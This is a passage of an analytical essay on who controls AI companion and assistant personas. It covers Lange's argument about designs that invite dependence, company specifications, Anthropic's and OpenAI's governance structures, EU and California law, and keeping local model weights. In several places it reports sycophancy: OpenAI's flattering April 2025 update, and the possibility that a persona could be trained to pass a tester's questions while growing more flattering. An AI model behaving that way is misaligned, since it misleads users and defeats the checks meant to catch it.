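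Lange objects to an owner combining complete control of a character with a design that invites people to expect a personal relationship, for example by giving a companion a name, a memory and lines such as "I'll always be here for you". Failing the conditions isn't wrong in itself. Novelists also control their characters completely, and readers still grow fond of them.

Lange argues that someone who deliberately leads others to rely on them takes on obligations. In Lange's hypothetical example, a financial firm's scripts teach its advisers to build intimacy with clients, so the firm can't later claim that it never promised anything. Even if the firm pays fair compensation and gives notice of every change, Lange thinks it is objectionable to keep encouraging clients to depend on advisers whom the firm can reassign or re-script at will, because this gives clients reason to expect a continuity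 that the firm can't guarantee.

Lange calls such designs *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against them that other reasons can outweigh. Even when it is outweighed, the owner still has duties to its users. An owner that profits from expectations it can't honour also has a weaker excuse than a non-profit would.

On this view, a company doesn't make amends for an update by undoing it. When Luka restored the January versions of long-standing users' companions, it made another product decision from outside the relationship. The companions could not apologise for the original change because they had not made it.

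### Two objections

Lange argues that the app's design leads users to expect a friend's constancy whatever they believe about the software. This is a reply to the objection that users may have no right to expect it, since they know a company runs the app. In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano secretly supplies the words with which Christian woos Roxane. Even if Roxane had known, she could not have held Christian answerable for words that weren't his. Terms of service don't settle the matter either, just as a disclaimer doesn't free a financial adviser from responsibility after months of cultivating a client's trust.

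Some evidence suggests that knowing the risks does little to protect users. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants worried about dependency and one-sided validation but often kept using the chatbots because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. One wanted a person to talk to instead but had no one. The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots this way at least weekly, so the study can't show how common such reliance is.

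Lange's reply is still weaker for some products than for others. If a user knows that the owner may change a companion next week, expecting it to stay the same seems more like a hope than a justified expectation. The argument is most convincing when the persona contradicts the small print by promising to stay, and less so when it openly tells users it may change. Vecchione's participants also described real benefits, including cheap and immediate support, and benefits of this kind could outweigh the wrong.

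Lange applies a milder version of the argument to general-purpose assistants. An owner that foresees and permits companion-like use must either steer users away from it or accept some of the same obligations.

The other objection is that owners must be able to repair harmful behaviour. OpenAI needed to withdraw its flattering April 2025 update within days, and a duty to leave the persona alone would have prevented that. This doesn't refute Lange's argument, because Lange doesn't condemn the power to revise a persona by itself, and the need for repairs may be one of the reasons that outweigh the wrong. The objection is stronger against Lange's practical proposals.

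Lange proposes three principles. Owners should not let a persona imply commitments they are unwilling to keep. They should separate their commercial interests from decisions about established relationships, as financial regulators require of advisers with conflicts of interest. This could involve independent review of updates, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. Owners should either avoid implying continuity or support it with warnings before a personality changes, an opt-out period, exportable histories, and help when a service closes.

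Letting users opt out makes sense when an owner changes a companion's tone. But if the owner is correcting sycophancy, the users most attached to the flattery will be the most likely to refuse the correction. Urgent safety repairs therefore need to be exempt from notice and opt-outs. An owner could then call any commercial change a safety repair, so the independent reviewer would have to check afterwards that the exemption was justified.

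Lange accepts that these principles would reduce the problem but not remove it, and leaves open how they would fit with existing regulation. How far any existing restraint binds an owner depends on what it keeps fixed, who can change it, who would detect a breach, and what consequences a breach would have.

### Published specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude come closest to fixing a persona's values, because they describe how the persona should behave when goals conflict. Both discourage sycophancy. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. But that rule applies to the assistant, and OpenAI can still choose which user signals it rewards in training and which version it releases.

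The owner can rewrite either document without anyone's consent. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. It keeps dated versions online, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023, as a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document that explains its reasoning, which it expects to keep revising. The new constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models but not some it trains for specialised uses.

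Revision can help. OpenAI's October 2025 addition on emotional reliance probably improved ChatGPT's intended character. But a national constitution restrains a government partly because the government can't amend it alone, while both companies can make revisions on their own.

A published specification makes some breaches visible, since anyone can compare the persona's replies with it. The comparison works best when outsiders test successive versions with the same questions. If no one runs such tests, an owner can train the persona to depart from the specification without changing the text. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the sycophantic April 2025 update. The company later promised to let such problems block a launch, but it alone decides how to apply that promise.

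For now, an owner that departs from its specification mainly risks its reputation. Consumer-protection authorities can act against companies that mislead customers, but a general aim such as honesty is harder to enforce than a price or a delivery date.

An owner that wanted to bind itself more tightly could put a measurable promise into its contracts. Suppose the invented companion app from earlier, with one million subscribers, promises that its persona will correct users' false beliefs at least as often as it does now. An independent tester checks each update with 800 new questions. If the rate has fallen by more than 5 percentage points, every subscriber gets a free month, which at $10 each would cost the owner $10 million. Users wouldn't have to notice the change, and the owner could still make the persona correct more errors.

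Such a promise would have gaps. The owner might train the persona to do well on that kind of question while it became more flattering about users' relationships or business plans. The owner would also come out ahead by breaking the promise if doing so brought in $30 million. But it would have to weigh a known cost against that gain, whereas today it faces only a vague risk of bad publicity.

### Promises about retired models

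In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model has about the development of future models, but it did not promise to act on them. Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API get at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a model.

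The promise to preserve weights keeps a model in existence but doesn't entitle anyone to talk to it. The promise is useful because a company can't restore a model it has deleted, even if many subscribers complain. Luka could offer its users the January 2023 version of Replika only because it still had that version.

Outsiders have almost no way to check that Anthropic has kept the files. OpenAI's practice of keeping a model available for about 90 days after its successor arrives is easier to verify, because users notice immediately if a model disappears early. The practice gives users time to compare the two versions and save their records, but OpenAI still removes the old persona afterward.

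Most owners in the record of companion disruptions did less than this. Do and colleagues judged that companies gave users inadequate advance information in 20 of the 30 cases and no practical help with the transition in 22. Notice was inadequate in three of the four cases in which the underlying model changed, and in all five that restricted what users and companions could discuss. Soulmate, a companion service that closed, gave about a week's warning.

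An owner may also be unable to keep such a promise. Do and colleagues list a case in which users of Janitor AI, a character-chat service, lost access because of an outside model supplier's terms. A company that rents its model can guarantee continuity only for as long as its supplier does.

### Anthropic after its share offering

Selling shares to the public usually exposes a company to investors who want higher profits. Before going public in November 2026, Anthropic designed its structure to limit these investors' influence. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

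Anthropic's stated purpose is too broad to determine a persona's character, since a blunt Claude and a gentle one could both serve it. Anthropic has also reworded it. Willison (2026) found that a 2021 document referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later documents replaced with humanity's long-term benefit.

Users can't enforce the purpose either. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors balance the three interests if together they own at least 2% of the company or, for a listed company, $2 million in shares. Directors owe no duty to members of the public who merely stand to benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as allowing a board to pursue both profit and a public mission, which leaves directors wide discretion.

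Anthropic therefore added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust has five seats, and Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

The seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company they own holds one share carrying 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic later issues. The founders could therefore block a resolution to put advertising in Claude even if every other shareholder voted for it. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes split the same way as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90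 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

The trust is several steps removed from decisions about Claude's manner. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to train the model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop some company decisions. Both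 accounts could be right if the trust's powers cover a few major decisions but not ordinary product changes.

It's also unclear how firmly the trust is protected. In October 2026, before the offering, loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the trust was not public, and presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares. Before the offering, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, but in the final design they carry votes only on limited matters.

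The structure removes one kind of commercial pressure, because outside shareholders can't vote to make Claude more flattering or to replace directors who refuse. But Anthropic still has to win customers and pay for computing. Its founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, so they have a personal interest in the share price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic's leaders have more freedom than most to give up some profit to protect Claude's character, but they could use the same freedom to change it.

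### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives formal control to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the October 2025 reorganisation, which also made the operating company a public benefit corporation, the foundation appoints that company's directors and can remove them. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, so it too gains when the company's value rises. At the time, nearly the same people sat on both boards.

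The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let its reorganisation proceed. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release. State officials can therefore question OpenAI's conduct, but no equivalent officials supervise Anthropic's trust.

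These commitments might stop an update that fed users' delusions, if the committee treated that as a safety problem. They wouldn't stop OpenAI from making ChatGPT slightly more agreeable or giving it a colder tone.

### European rules on changing a service

Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770, which covers contracts for digital content and services, is the law that most directly addresses re-tuning. It applies when a company supplies a service over time and changes it beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. The company may make such a change only if:

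- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the company explains the change clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. A subscriber who had paid $69.99 for a year of Replika and cancelled after three months would get back about $52 for the remaining nine months.

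A company doesn't have to meet these conditions for repairs, meaning changes made only to keep the service as the contract requires. But the rules only weakly limit commercial changes. The directive's preamble lists a new technical environment, growing numbers of users and other important operational reasons as valid reasons for a change, and a company can write several of them into its terms.

How a court would treat a change of character is uncertain. The test for harm is objective, based on the service's nature and purpose and the normal features of similar services. A companion that suddenly rejected affection might well fail it, because affection is what the subscriber paid for. A general assistant that corrected fewer mistakes would be a harder case, because subscribers would have to discover the decline and then show that it was more than minor. Consumer organisations can bring collective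 actions under the directive, which helps when many people each suffer a small loss.

Cancellation is also a poor remedy for someone who wants the old companion back. Under Article 19, the company can instead let the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. If that service still conforms to the contract, the right to cancel doesn't apply. Lange proposes a similar opt-out. An owner facing many cancellations would have a financial reason to keep the old version running, although it could decide that refunds were cheaper.

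### Companion-chatbot and data-protection law

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was written for products like Replika. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts
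- remind known minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from known minors.

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives the law more force than any published specification, but an owner could comply with every requirement and still replace a companion's personality overnight. An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the commercial causes of sycophancy by restricting reward patterns that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

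Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka €5 million in a decision announced in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not adequately informed them about it, and had no effective way to keep children out, although it claimed to exclude them. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

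The fine was large for a company of Luka's size. If all 250,000 subscribers it reported in March 2023 had paid $69.99 a year, its annual subscription income would have been $17.5 million, and the fine would have equaled about four months of it. None of the violations concerned the removal of erotic roleplay or the grief it caused. Luka could have changed every companion's personality each week without breaching the rules at issue, as long as it handled the data properly.

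Safety and data rules can even make a persona less stable, because an owner may have to add reminders, restrict subjects or exclude some users to comply. Those changes may be well worth making, but they mean that stronger chatbot laws won't necessarily make personas more stable.

| Restraint | What it fixes | Who can alter it | Who could detect a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
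| Published specification | Intended behaviour | The owner | Outside testers, in part | Mainly reputation |
| Anthropic's promise to keep weights | A retired model's survival, not access to it | Anthropic | Almost nobody outside | Reputation |
| Anthropic's corporate structure | Who chooses the directors | Founders, trust and other shareholders, under partly unpublished rules | Trustees, directors and large shareholders | Directors' seats or a shareholder lawsuit |
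| OpenAI's corporate structure | Priority of the mission in safety matters | OpenAI, subject to state oversight | Foundation directors and two attorneys general | A halted release or legal action |
| EU Article 19 | Conditions for changing a service | EU legislators | Subscribers and consumer groups | Cancellations and refunds |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis procedures and protection of minors | California's legislators | Users and their families | At least $1,000 per violation |
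| EU data-protection law | Handling of personal data | EU legislators | National authorities | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Only the published specification addresses how a persona should weigh honesty against approval, and the company that owns the persona can easily change that document without anyone else's agreement. Users who want a persona that no company can change need a version they can keep their own copy of.

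### What users can hold themselves

Developers can often request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. This protects them from ordinary updates, and a technically skilled user can run a companion the same way. But the owner still operates the machines, so it can change the filters or serving system around the model, and it eventually retires the version. Using a dated version postpones a change and gives the user a fixed point for comparison.

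Exporting a conversation preserves what the companion said, but not the model that would generate its future replies. European law entitles people to a portable copy of personal data they have provided, and many services let users download past chats. Do and colleagues note that when Inflection shifted its focus from its assistant Pi to business products, it gave users tools to export their conversations.

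Downloadable models limit the owner's control further. Once a user has a copy of the weights, the developer can't retrain that copy, add a sponsor's instructions to it or withdraw it. Lange writes that the objection doesn't apply to a companion that runs on the user's own machine and whose character the user controls, because no outsider can revise the relationship.

The main practical limit is memory. Weights usually take 16 bits each, but compression can reduce this to about 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The memory needed for the weights alone is then:

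20 billion × 0.5 bytes = 10 gigabytes

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes

1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A good laptop can run the smallest of these models, while the largest needs specialised equipment. Renting a server solves the hardware problem but makes the user depend on an outside company again, though they can move the same weights to another host if that company closes. Neither option helps people attached to ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the models behind them. Users can only recreate those companions on a different model, and lose some of the original's judgement.

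Some owners could make it easier for users to leave when they close a service. Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, introduced OpenMoxie, software meant to let the community preserve the robot's basic functions after the company's servers shut down. A companion company could similarly release its final model if it owned the model rather than renting it, although it might fear helping competitors or losing control over unsafe uses.

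Holding the weights also makes the user responsible for repairs. A downloaded model that flatters its user will keep doing so unless the user fixes it. The user can edit its instructions or retrain it, but may be tempted to remove the same candour that a company under commercial pressure would remove. The company can't change a private copy to raise revenue, but the copy's honesty then depends on whether the user wants honest answers.
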